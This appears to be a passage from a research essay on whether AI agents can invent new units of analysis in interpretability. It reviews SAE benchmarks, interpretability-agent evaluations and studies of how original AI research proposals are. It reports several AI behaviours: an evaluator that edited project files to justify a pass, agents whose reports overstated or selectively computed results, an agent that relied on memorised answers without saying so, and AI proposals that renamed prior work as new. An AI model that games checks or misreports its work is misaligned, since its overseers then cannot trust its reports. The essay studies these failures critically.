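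Luck in training probably isn't the main reason F1 rose, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found little variation between repeated runs of most SAEs. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to one synthetic model, and he planned to build several with different properties. Another reader had already set a group of Claude agents the same task and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any active latent whose removal doesn't hurt reconstruction, about a third of them. This method outscored the classifiers trained with the right answers, so 0.97 was not the upper limit. The reader had not tried it on a real language model either.

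Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, got similar results on a different problem. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he spent months tuning the training of a small GPT-2-type language model, then left an agent to work on it overnight. The agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that interact with each other. One commenter on Chanin's post thought the agent mostly changed settings, and another, the Gemini probe researcher, pointed out that the last reported improvement was a change of random seed. Karpathy doubts that the gains will carry over smoothly to work that is hard to measure.

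### Scores that assume the unit

A higher F1 on SynthSAEBench means that an SAE's latents match the known directions better. No result on this benchmark could show that directions are the wrong unit, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built every activation out of directions. If an agent wrote a good method for finding curves, the method would find none in this data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limitation and mention that real networks may contain phenomena they did not think to model.

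Such a method would also score poorly on data that did contain a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle and the benchmark lists each day as a separate true direction. One method describes a day by its two coordinates on the circle, which reconstruct every day exactly. The horizontal coordinate is positive for three of the seven days. Treated as a detector for the one day it matches best, it is right a third of the time when it fires, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Seven latents, one for each day, would score 1, so the evaluator would rank them higher even if the network itself used the circle to calculate with days.

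Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a stronger conclusion from their benchmark than it supports. They find that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not recover every feature even when the features are directions, and they conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the assumption that features are directions. The result does show that SAEs have problems even when that assumption holds, but real networks could also violate it, and then better SAEs would fix only part of the problem.

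Chanin asked Claude to improve SAEs, and it did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can quickly improve an existing unit, but almost no evidence on whether it could have proposed a different one. Testing that would require a task whose outer score doesn't prescribe a unit, just as a game's score doesn't prescribe a strategy. The prediction test based on the chess study's teachability filter is a candidate.

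### Searching over the evaluator

An agent could also search for better evaluators, but something would then have to score those evaluators. AlphaEvolve already allows a little of this. It can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as a solution's simplicity, and it can evolve the instructions in its own prompts. The user still supplies the main evaluator. In practice, people search over evaluators by hand, as Kramár and colleagues did when they changed the metric that rewarded crashes.

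*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) provides materials for a more systematic search. It tests SAE benchmarks on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. It adds three deliberately damaged SAEs, including one with its decoder directions shuffled, and a perfect one made from the true features. A useful benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last. A language model could propose new benchmarks in a loop like FunSearch's, with each scored on how well it reproduced the true ranking. The winner might then work on real networks, where nobody knows the true features. But the true ranking comes from a model whose features are directions, so the search would favour benchmarks that test for directions.

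Preference training has a similar chain of evaluators. Lu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges answers. Its designers had revised an earlier version because it favoured long answers, and they justified the revision by how closely the new scores agreed with people's votes in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. The chain ends with human preferences, which are a reasonable standard for a chatbot but a worse one for deciding how to divide a network, since people may prefer parts that are easy to label.

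If evaluators for units are checked against one another, the last check could be against the behaviour of real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building synthetic models on different assumptions about features and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. In the one such comparison they have made, SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns known from SAEs trained on language models, including the Matryoshka SAE's good latents and poor reconstruction. They leave synthetic curves for later work and say that evaluating SAEs on them is difficult.

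An agent could run this comparison as a search. Each candidate would be a program that generates synthetic activations, scored by how closely SAEs trained on its output behave like SAEs trained on a real network. A candidate built from curves, or from something nobody has yet named, could score higher than one built from directions. People would still choose which behaviours to compare, and the general argument about evaluators would apply to that choice. Two quite different candidates could also match the real network equally well on every chosen behaviour, and the score would then not show which one's units were better.

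## What interpretability agents do with units they are given

When Claude worked on the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it could rewrite the SAE. Researchers give most interpretability agents a finished dictionary of latents, or a list of attention heads and MLPs, and ask what the parts do. The agents still have to write test texts, choose experiments and decide between explanations, but they work with units chosen beforehand.

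### Finding one latent among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tests how well agents can find the latent that represents a named concept. It uses SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese, job postings or clinical symptoms, and a layer whose dictionary has 131,072 latents. The agent can send up to 64 texts at a time to a tool, which returns either the latents that respond most strongly or the activations of latents the agent wants to compare. The agent can use the tool as often as it likes before submitting the number of one latent.

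The researchers compare that latent with a reference that people picked from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. They call the reference "Expert", but no expert did the task under the same conditions. The agent sees neither the reference nor the scoring texts.

The Rank score measures how prominent the latent is, compared with the rest of the dictionary, on texts about the concept. If $r$ is the average position of the agent's latent and $r_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference,

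$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{ref}}}{r + r_{\text{ref}}}$$

An agent scores 100 if its latent is as prominent as the reference latent, and 20 if its latent ranks 45th on average and the reference ranks 5th. Selectivity measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from controls, such as an English text about Portuguese. If $A$ is the chance that a text about the concept activates the latent more than a control does, the score is $100(2A - 1)$. A latent that separates them no better than chance scores 0, and one that separates them perfectly scores 100.

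To compute the steering score, the researchers add the latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text, and GPT-4o rates how strongly the text expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the gain in this rating over the better of two controls (no change and a random direction), as a percentage of 4. The overall score is the average of all three scores.

Tan and colleagues gave each of ten agent configurations three attempts at every task. A configuration is a model with the software that runs it. The table shows the reference, the agents that led on at least one score, and the weakest agent.

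| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The best agents nearly match the reference on selectivity but reach only about half its steering score. The steering gap is hard to interpret because the tool shows activations and ranks but not the effects of steering, so the agents apparently could not test those effects before submitting their latents. At least one reference latent, the one for cats, also came from Neuronpedia's steering presets, which gives it an advantage on this score.

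The agents' mistakes in reading their own results are clearer evidence of a weakness. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a latent that responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a latent for clinical symptoms that activated at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called this negligible in its report. Agents were careful in some other cases. On the cat task, Opus 5 found that a promising latent also fired on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", worked out that it detected the letters "cat", and rejected it.

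On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different latent from the reference. Both latents separated the scoring texts perfectly, and Sol's steered slightly better (88.8 against 85.0) but activated much more weakly, so its Rank score was only 3.97. The dictionary seems to contain at least two latents for Portuguese, as one would expect from feature splitting. The benchmark can't credit an agent for noticing this, because the answer is a single number. The task is to choose one of 131,072 latents, so it doesn't test whether agents can judge if latents are the right kind of unit to look for.

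### Explaining latents and circuits

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent finds latents and another explains them. The first agent runs groups of prompts, such as sentences in different languages, through a model and looks for latents that are much more active on one group than on the others. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

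The explainer starts from a one-shot label. It writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the label based on the results. In one case, the first label mentioned only expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised labels added that the latent responds to informal French.

A refined label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison favored refined labels, because each one-shot label competed against up to four of them. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent had also revised its labels to do better on the same seven metrics used to rank them.

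*Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes a similar method for latents that are hard to interpret. Its explanations predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing automatic methods, and one latent turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. The paper suggests that people could learn "AI-native" concepts this way. Such a concept might be as new as the ones that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero, but it would still be the meaning of one latent in a dictionary. Another agent, described in *From Input to Output* (2026), explains a latent by its effects on the model's output as well as by the texts that activate it.

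Circuits are harder to explain because several parts work together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The agent gets example inputs and outputs and a list of the attention heads and MLPs that matter. It has to work out what each part does and what the whole circuit is for.

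Each part also has one of five tags, such as "mapper" or "aggregator". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, choosing the right tag 79% of the time, whereas always answering "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at inferring the overall task, scoring 83%. Agents mostly failed at the testing stage, because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed. In Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, Claude correctly explained 8 of the 10 parts of an arithmetic circuit.

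Khan and colleagues showed the agent the five tags only after it had written and tested its own hypotheses, because they did not want the tags to constrain its reasoning. The agent therefore described what a part does in its own words, but it did not decide what the parts were.

### Mechanist and its library of 32 methods

Mechanist, the system by Wang and colleagues, has much more freedom. People set only its objective and the criteria for success. It can consult a graph of about 13,000 interpretability studies and a larger one of 43 million papers from 26 fields. It also has a library of 32 methods in 11 families, including probes, SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and several ways of deleting or replacing parts of a network. Each method comes with code, instructions and advice on what to try if it fails.

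Mechanist also found that an image generator can pick up a preference from pictures that don't show it. Mechanist trained a student model on fruit pictures from a teacher model that preferred bananas, after removing every picture of a banana. The student drew a banana as its favourite fruit 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the student of an ordinary teacher.

In its study of beliefs in Pythia-1B, Mechanist also identified three attention heads, besides the one described earlier, that matter for answering factual questions when a prompt mentions someone's false belief. For example, a prompt might say that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model can go wrong about where the final is, or about where James thinks it is. Setting the three heads to zero cut accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21, and raised accuracy on questions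 about the person's belief to 1.00. Amplifying the right heads for each question produced a net gain of 8.8% on a combined test, compared with 3.1% for a hint in the prompt.

Mechanist also searched the labels of an existing SAE for Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. It found a latent linked to alpha helices, a common coiled shape in proteins, and steered the model with it. The predicted share of helix in the resulting proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random latent gave 43.2%.

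All of these findings about model internals concern attention heads or the latents of an existing SAE. Mechanist may have used one method from outside the library. It ranked heads by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's output is to its weights, and Wang and colleagues do not name this method in describing the library. But the method had already been published, and the library contains other ways of ranking weights by sensitivity.

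The closest thing to a new concept is the division of questions into three kinds: plain facts, facts about which someone holds a false belief, and the false belief itself. This division draws on research into how people reason about each other's minds. It is useful, but it classifies questions and adds no new way to divide the network.

The smaller graph probably pushes Mechanist towards combining known methods. It classifies each study by what the researchers examined, what they wanted to use it for, and their method, and Mechanist can look for combinations that few people have tried. Before 2025, parameter components could not have shown up as a gap, because the graph would have had no entry for them. The larger graph seems a more likely source of new units, since an analogy with neuroscience apparently led people to the J-space.

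The library helps Mechanist use existing methods reliably. Wang and colleagues gave Mechanist only the main claims of 16 published papers and asked it to test them. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on four criteria, roughly 9% to 13% above Claude Code without the library. In one steering experiment, Mechanist used the method the claim required, while Claude Code substituted a different one.

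### Why matching published findings is a weak test

An obvious way to test an interpretability agent is to see whether it rediscovers what people found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tries this on six published circuits with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. In one task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received the list of parts in each circuit, ran experiments to find what each part did, and grouped them by role.

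The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but no better than those of a simpler system that received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanations in a single pass. The comparison covers only final answers, so an agent gets no credit for designing good experiments.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

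Another problem is that the agent may rely on memory. Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and their roles without running any experiments, but it never mentioned this while working on the task. To see how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed randomly shuffled numbers into its experimental results. Accuracy dropped substantially only when the shuffled numbers made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was therefore using the experiments to some extent, but its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could come from memory or from an ability to see the pattern through the noise.

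Comparison with the published labels would be useless for a new unit, because an agent that found a better way to divide the network would match none of them.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answers. An attention head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines which tokens it attends to and another (OV) that determines what it writes. The researchers swap the KQ weights of two heads and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, then do the same separately for the OV weights. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

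$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little, so the JSD should be small.

They then score each way of grouping the heads. For a head with average distance $a$ to the rest of its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the silhouette score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$, the score is 0.2. A grouping's score is the average over its heads and can range from −1 to 1.

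On the five tasks scored this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and people's between 0.02 and 0.21. In four of the five tasks, higher scores tended to go with closer agreement with people's groupings. But even people's groupings scored low, which may mean that heads do not fall into clean groups. The measure also depends on treating the head as the unit. It can show which of two groupings of heads is better, but it cannot compare heads with SAE latents, because a latent has no weights in the network to swap.

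### Checking the code behind a report

When an agent writes up its own research, someone also needs to check that the report matches what the agent did. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator on Claude Code that reads a project's report and reruns its code. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Half of the agents' projects replicated published work, and the other half addressed open-ended questions.

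Some of the agents' reports claimed more than the results supported. One agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the published account of the Mary and John circuit, although its version of the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another computed its main correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. A third called a circuit important even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

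The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human judges found, and another 51 that the judges missed. The 51 may be somewhat inflated, because each check ran three times and a single failure counted. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, but this figure includes the human projects, so it is not evidence that agents do worse than people. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

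A claim that a new unit beats an old one would need this kind of check. The comparison depends on code for both units, and an agent could easily make its own unit look better by testing on a subset that favors it.

### Where a person fixed the unit

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a task that gives agents more freedom than the others do. Agents start from existing code for SAEs and may change the encoder, the decoder, the training objective or anything else that helps. Their main goal is to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity on the activations of real language models, and any improvement has to hold for two families of models. But an agent that came up with the transcoder's training target would probably score badly on reconstruction.

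The table places each system on the scale of research moves described earlier.

| System | What people supplied | What the agent decides | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents tested by Tan and colleagues | Dictionary, layer and concept | Which latent fits | Run a known method |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Dictionary and metrics | Which latents to examine and how to label them | Run a known method |
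| Khan and colleagues | The parts of a circuit | What each part does | Run a known method |
| Haklay and colleagues | The parts of a circuit | What each part does and which belong together | Run a known method |
| Mechanist | Objective, criteria and 32 methods | Hypotheses, methods and experiments | Combine known methods |
| SAE task in *The Agentic Scientist* | Starting code and score | Any part of the SAE or its training | Change what is optimised (allowed by the task) |

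Bai and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, but even these could specify the kind of answer, such as the circuits for sarcasm. Agents may also gain little from the current units. Barez and colleagues report that tools for examining a model's internals, such as activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations), have not clearly helped interpretability agents, which can also work from a model's behaviour alone.

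A few searches found no agent that proposed a way of dividing a network that its designers had not supplied, though they could easily have missed one. Most of the systems here had no way to submit such a proposal, because their answer had to be a latent's number, a label, a role for a head or a better score. Mechanist, the main exception, could have proposed a new kind of part, but its published case studies used attention heads and the latents of an existing SAE.

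## How original AI-generated research ideas are

Unlike most interpretability agents, a language model that writes research proposals isn't restricted to a given unit of analysis. Several groups have tested how original these proposals are. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "novel" can mean four different things.

| Sense of "novel" | How to check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New to the rater | Ask the rater | The encoder that Claude adapted from a 2010 paper, which Chanin had not heard of |
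| New to the literature | Search everything published | A larger cap set than anyone had found |
| New in wording | Compare the texts | A known method with its technical terms replaced |
| New in kind | Try to restate it in the existing vocabulary | Splitting a network's weights instead of its activations |

An idea can be new in one of these senses but not the others. For example, training a standard SAE on a model released last week is new to the literature but not new in kind. Most studies of AI ideas measure whether an idea is new to the reader, which is neither P-creativity nor H-creativity in Boden's terms.

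### Two studies of one idea generator

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and ranked the distinct ones in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI's writing.

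Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether a proposal came from an AI or a human. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI proposals and 4.68 for the human ones.

The human proposals were probably not the writers' best. Most writers came up with an idea on the spot, and on average writers ranked theirs in about the top 43% of their past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study sampled many ideas from the AI but took only one from each person. The reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

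Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used the same generator, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave their 13 experts the opposite instruction, which was to presume plagiarism and look for its source. The 50 documents they examined were 36 new proposals, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers piece by piece, and a 4 meant that much of it mixed two or three earlier papers without credit.

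Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the source papers to check the high scores. These researchers confirmed scores of 5 for seven documents and 4 for five, or 24% of the 50. Another six documents had unconfirmed high scores, bringing the total to 36%. The experts still rated 16 documents (32%) as mostly or completely novel, even though they were looking for copying.

The instruction may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more, and the confirmed figures account for these changes. Nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the 24% can't be compared with a human rate of copying.

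Both results can be correct. Two of the four examples from the 2024 study turned out to be among the confirmed cases, and the original reviewers, who spent about half an hour on each review, had not identified the source of at least one of them. Suppose that a thorough search would have lowered 24% of the AI proposals to a novelty score of 2 and left the others at 5.64 on average. The new average would be

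$$0.76 \times 5.64 + 0.24 \times 2 \approx 4.77$$

which is just below the human 4.84. The human average would probably fall as well, by an amount that nobody has measured. The 2024 result is good evidence that the AI proposals seemed new to experts, but weak evidence that they were new to the literature.

Ratings of proposals are also a poor guide to the research that follows. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a language model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from, and they scored the human ideas higher on many of the measures.

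### Why automatic checks miss renamed ideas

The generator in both studies included a novelty check. Claude wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and compared each proposal with the ten most relevant of up to 100 results. This removed only about 1% of proposals.

One proposal from the 2024 study that passed the novelty check was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which estimates how unsure a language model is by comparing several of its answers to the same question. A 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues had already proposed this method. It uses a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of answers is connected, and the proposal calls its equivalent a "resonance graph". A search for "resonance" is unlikely to return a paper that doesn't use the word. The check then compares the proposal with ten other papers, correctly finds no match among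 them, and passes it.

Gupta and Pruthi tested this explanation by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the match 88.8% of the time when given a disguised proposal and its source together, but only 51.3% of the time when it had to search for the source. GPT-4o's rates were 89.0% and 68.5% respectively. Turnitin, a commercial service that looks for matching text, detected none of the 36 disguised proposals that the researchers submitted. An idea borrowed from three papers is probably even harder to detect, because it only partly matches each one.

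In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks for originality. Where a check needed a model as judge, they used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each to make 380 proposals, and let the check read up to 20 papers, including the source. They also collected 400 AI ideas that contained something researchers later published. A good check should reject the disguised papers and pass the later-published ideas.

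| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Filter from the 2024 idea study | 380 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% |

Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into a few claims, looks for earlier claims that cover each one, and has Sonnet 4.6 judge the whole list. It did about as well as CoI-Agent, and both did clearly better than the rest. In these tests, which used a newer judge and a fixed set of related papers, the filter that removed 1% of proposals in the earlier work rejected nearly all proposals.

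These results show that a 2026 model can recognise a disguised paper, but not that it can find the source on its own, because the source was always among the papers supplied. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises and the ideas it then judged.

Grading how novel an idea is seems harder than spotting a copy. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a grade from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative), based on the reviewers' scores. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, graded each test idea using its related papers. GPT-5 did best, with an average F1 of 17.2 out of 100 across the five grades, and no model correctly gave any idea the lowest grade. GPT-5's grades were off by 0.93 on average, compared with 0.86 for a program that always answers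 3.

The models' written reasons closely resembled the reviewers'. A judge can therefore sensibly explain what is old and new in an idea and still grade it inaccurately.

Newer systems have a different problem with RINoBench. According to *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six current systems described 58% of the top-graded ideas as already studied, but only 28% of the lowest-graded ones. The models may remember the papers. A separate recognition test, run without any search, flagged 72% of the top-graded ideas and 33% of the lowest-graded. Given one idea that reviewers rated highly and one they rated poorly, the systems gave the highly rated one a higher novelty grade about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. RINoBench is therefore a doubtful test for any model trained on the papers it contains.

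### Whether newer models have more original ideas

None of these later studies repeated Gupta and Pruthi's source search with ideas from a newer model. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compared five more elaborate ways of generating ideas, including one that used GPT-5.1 and one that used Gemini 3 Pro. Six experts gave 30 ratings on a scale of 0 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro and Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that debate ideas, averaged 4.17 for novelty, while a model that only criticised and revised its own draft averaged 2.17.

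Saraogi and colleagues suggest that the better workflows reduce plagiarism, but they did not check for it. They also included no human proposals, and with only five AI proposals, one unusually good or bad proposal could decide a workflow's rank. Their study updates the 2024 finding that AI ideas seem new to experts, but it adds almost no evidence on whether the ideas are new to the literature.

Ideas that match later papers are better evidence of originality. Liu and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 ideas starting from 30 papers. In 407 of them (14%), another model matched at least one contribution to papers published after Sonnet's training ended and none to earlier papers. A current model can therefore sometimes anticipate later papers as well as repeat earlier ones. However, the labelling model compared each idea with only the eight nearest earlier papers, so it could have missed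 older sources. Ideas that researchers reach independently within months are also likely to be natural next steps, and few would be new kinds of idea.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one expert read 30 pairs of ideas. Each pair had one AI idea and one that earlier evidence suggested was novel. The expert judged none of the AI ideas novel, including those from GPT-5.4. But the researchers had chosen 25 of the pairs because an AI judge had got them wrong, so the sample doesn't show how often AI ideas are novel in general.

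Mathematics gives a clearer idea of how often apparently new results turn out to be old. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a public record of AI work on Erdős problems. In at least 57 entries, AI systems worked without significant human help and nobody had identified comparable literature. In at least 24 others, someone later found comparable literature. About three in ten of the results that first looked new had some precedent.

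*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that after an AI system called Aristotle proved the result, a forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing. This makes an earlier solution unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A new result can also rest on existing ideas. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood comments on an OpenAI result about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. She says that closely related ideas already existed and that the AI's paper did not reference them properly.

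Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, come closest to testing for ideas that are new in kind. They gave models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, in which the model designs experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. They then had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe.
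- *Composed* ones put published parts together in a new combination.
- *Modified* ones change the structure of at least one part.
- *Invented* ones contain a structural part that does not exist in the literature.

No submission counted as Invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newest models seem to change borrowed parts more often. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best human attempts in less than half the computing time.

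But the human experts invented nothing either. Their submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. The goal of every task was also to improve a score within 40 hours of computing, which gives anyone good reason to stick to known parts. So although the result is good evidence that models can outperform experts without inventing anything, it is weak evidence about whether models could invent something when a problem required it.

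### Where SAEs and superposition came from

The strongest reply to the plagiarism findings is that interpretability researchers borrowed their units too. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a method in *Nature* for describing small patches of photographs. They wrote each patch $I$ as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, each in some amount $a_i$, and chose the patterns and amounts to minimise

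$$\lVert I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $S$ penalises amounts other than zero. One choice for it is $|a_i|$. If the patch becomes an activation vector, the patterns become the directions $d_f$ and the amounts become $z_f$, this is the SAE's training objective. Olshausen and Field's patterns came out as short edges at various angles, much like the ones that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. The main difference is that they worked out the amounts for each patch by a separate optimisation, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one step.

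The idea of superposition has at least two precursors. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. One would expect such a network to contain polysemantic neurons.

Compressed sensing, which David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others developed in the 2000s, explains how many features can fit in far fewer dimensions. If only $k$ of the $n$ numbers in a list are nonzero, roughly a small constant times $k \ln(n/k)$ measurements are enough to recover the list. For a million features with ten active at a time, $k \ln(n/k)$ is about 115, so a few hundred dimensions could be enough in principle.

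If experts searched for the source of the 2023 SAE work as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did, they would probably score the method 4 or 5, ignoring whether the work credited its sources. Dictionary learning was decades old, and researchers had already applied it to a language model. In Jaffe and Sherburn's scheme, the SAE would probably be Composed or Modified. Neither test would detect a change in what a whole field considers the parts of a network. An AI proposal that scores badly on such tests could still introduce a useful unit.

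However, the comparison doesn't excuse the copied proposals. The resonance proposal took an existing method for measuring a language model's uncertainty and used it for the same purpose under new terms. Restoring the original terms loses nothing, so the proposal fails the restatement test for a new unit. The SAE researchers, by contrast, applied a method from another field to a problem that the existing units handled badly, and they cited the older work.

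Crediting earlier work also helps other researchers. Someone who knows that a "resonance graph" is a weighted adjacency matrix can look up what mathematicians have already proved about it.

Finding a source for an agent's idea doesn't show that the agent can't invent a unit. The source counts against the agent mainly when it is in the same field and already has the same unit, because then the agent has changed only the name. The 24% figure is good evidence that a language model can present old work as new, so someone needs to search hard for earlier work before crediting a model with an invention. But a researcher who wants one new unit can throw away many copies if the search is reliable.

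A narrow range of ideas would be a bigger obstacle, since even a perfect check can't recover an idea the model never produces. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as Claude generated more. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals were also more alike than those of human papers. Both measurements used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics in language processing. Nobody seems to have repeated them with a 2026 model asked to suggest ways of dividing a network.

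## How agents respond to results that do not fit

Most new units in interpretability followed a result that the old unit could not explain, usually by a year or more. An agent that explains such results away has little reason to propose a new unit, even if it can come up with a wide range of ideas.

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts people's reactions to contradictory evidence into seven kinds. Chinn and Brewer drew on the history of science and on studies of students, and thought that scientists and children react in basically the same ways. The Arabic-script latent that does not activate on some instances of "al-" can illustrate all seven. Suppose a researcher's theory is that a layer is made of latents with one meaning each, and that this one means Arabic script.

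| Response | What the researcher does | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Publishes the label without mentioning the misses | No | No |
| Reject | Blames a bug in the code that splits text into tokens | No | No |
| Exclude | Calls prefixes a question for people who study grammar | Doesn't need to decide | No |
| Hold in abeyance | Lists the misses as an open problem that a better SAE should fix | Yes | No |
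| Reinterpret | Says the sparsity penalty moved those cases to another latent, and the network still has one direction for Arabic script | Yes | No |
| Make a peripheral change | Relabels the latent "Arabic script, except some cases of 'al-'" | Yes | Only at the edges |
| Change the theory | Stops treating latents as the parts and looks for a surface on which both latents lie | Yes | Yes |

In *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, Chinn and Brewer (1998) later added an eighth response, in which a person says they are unsure whether the data are valid.

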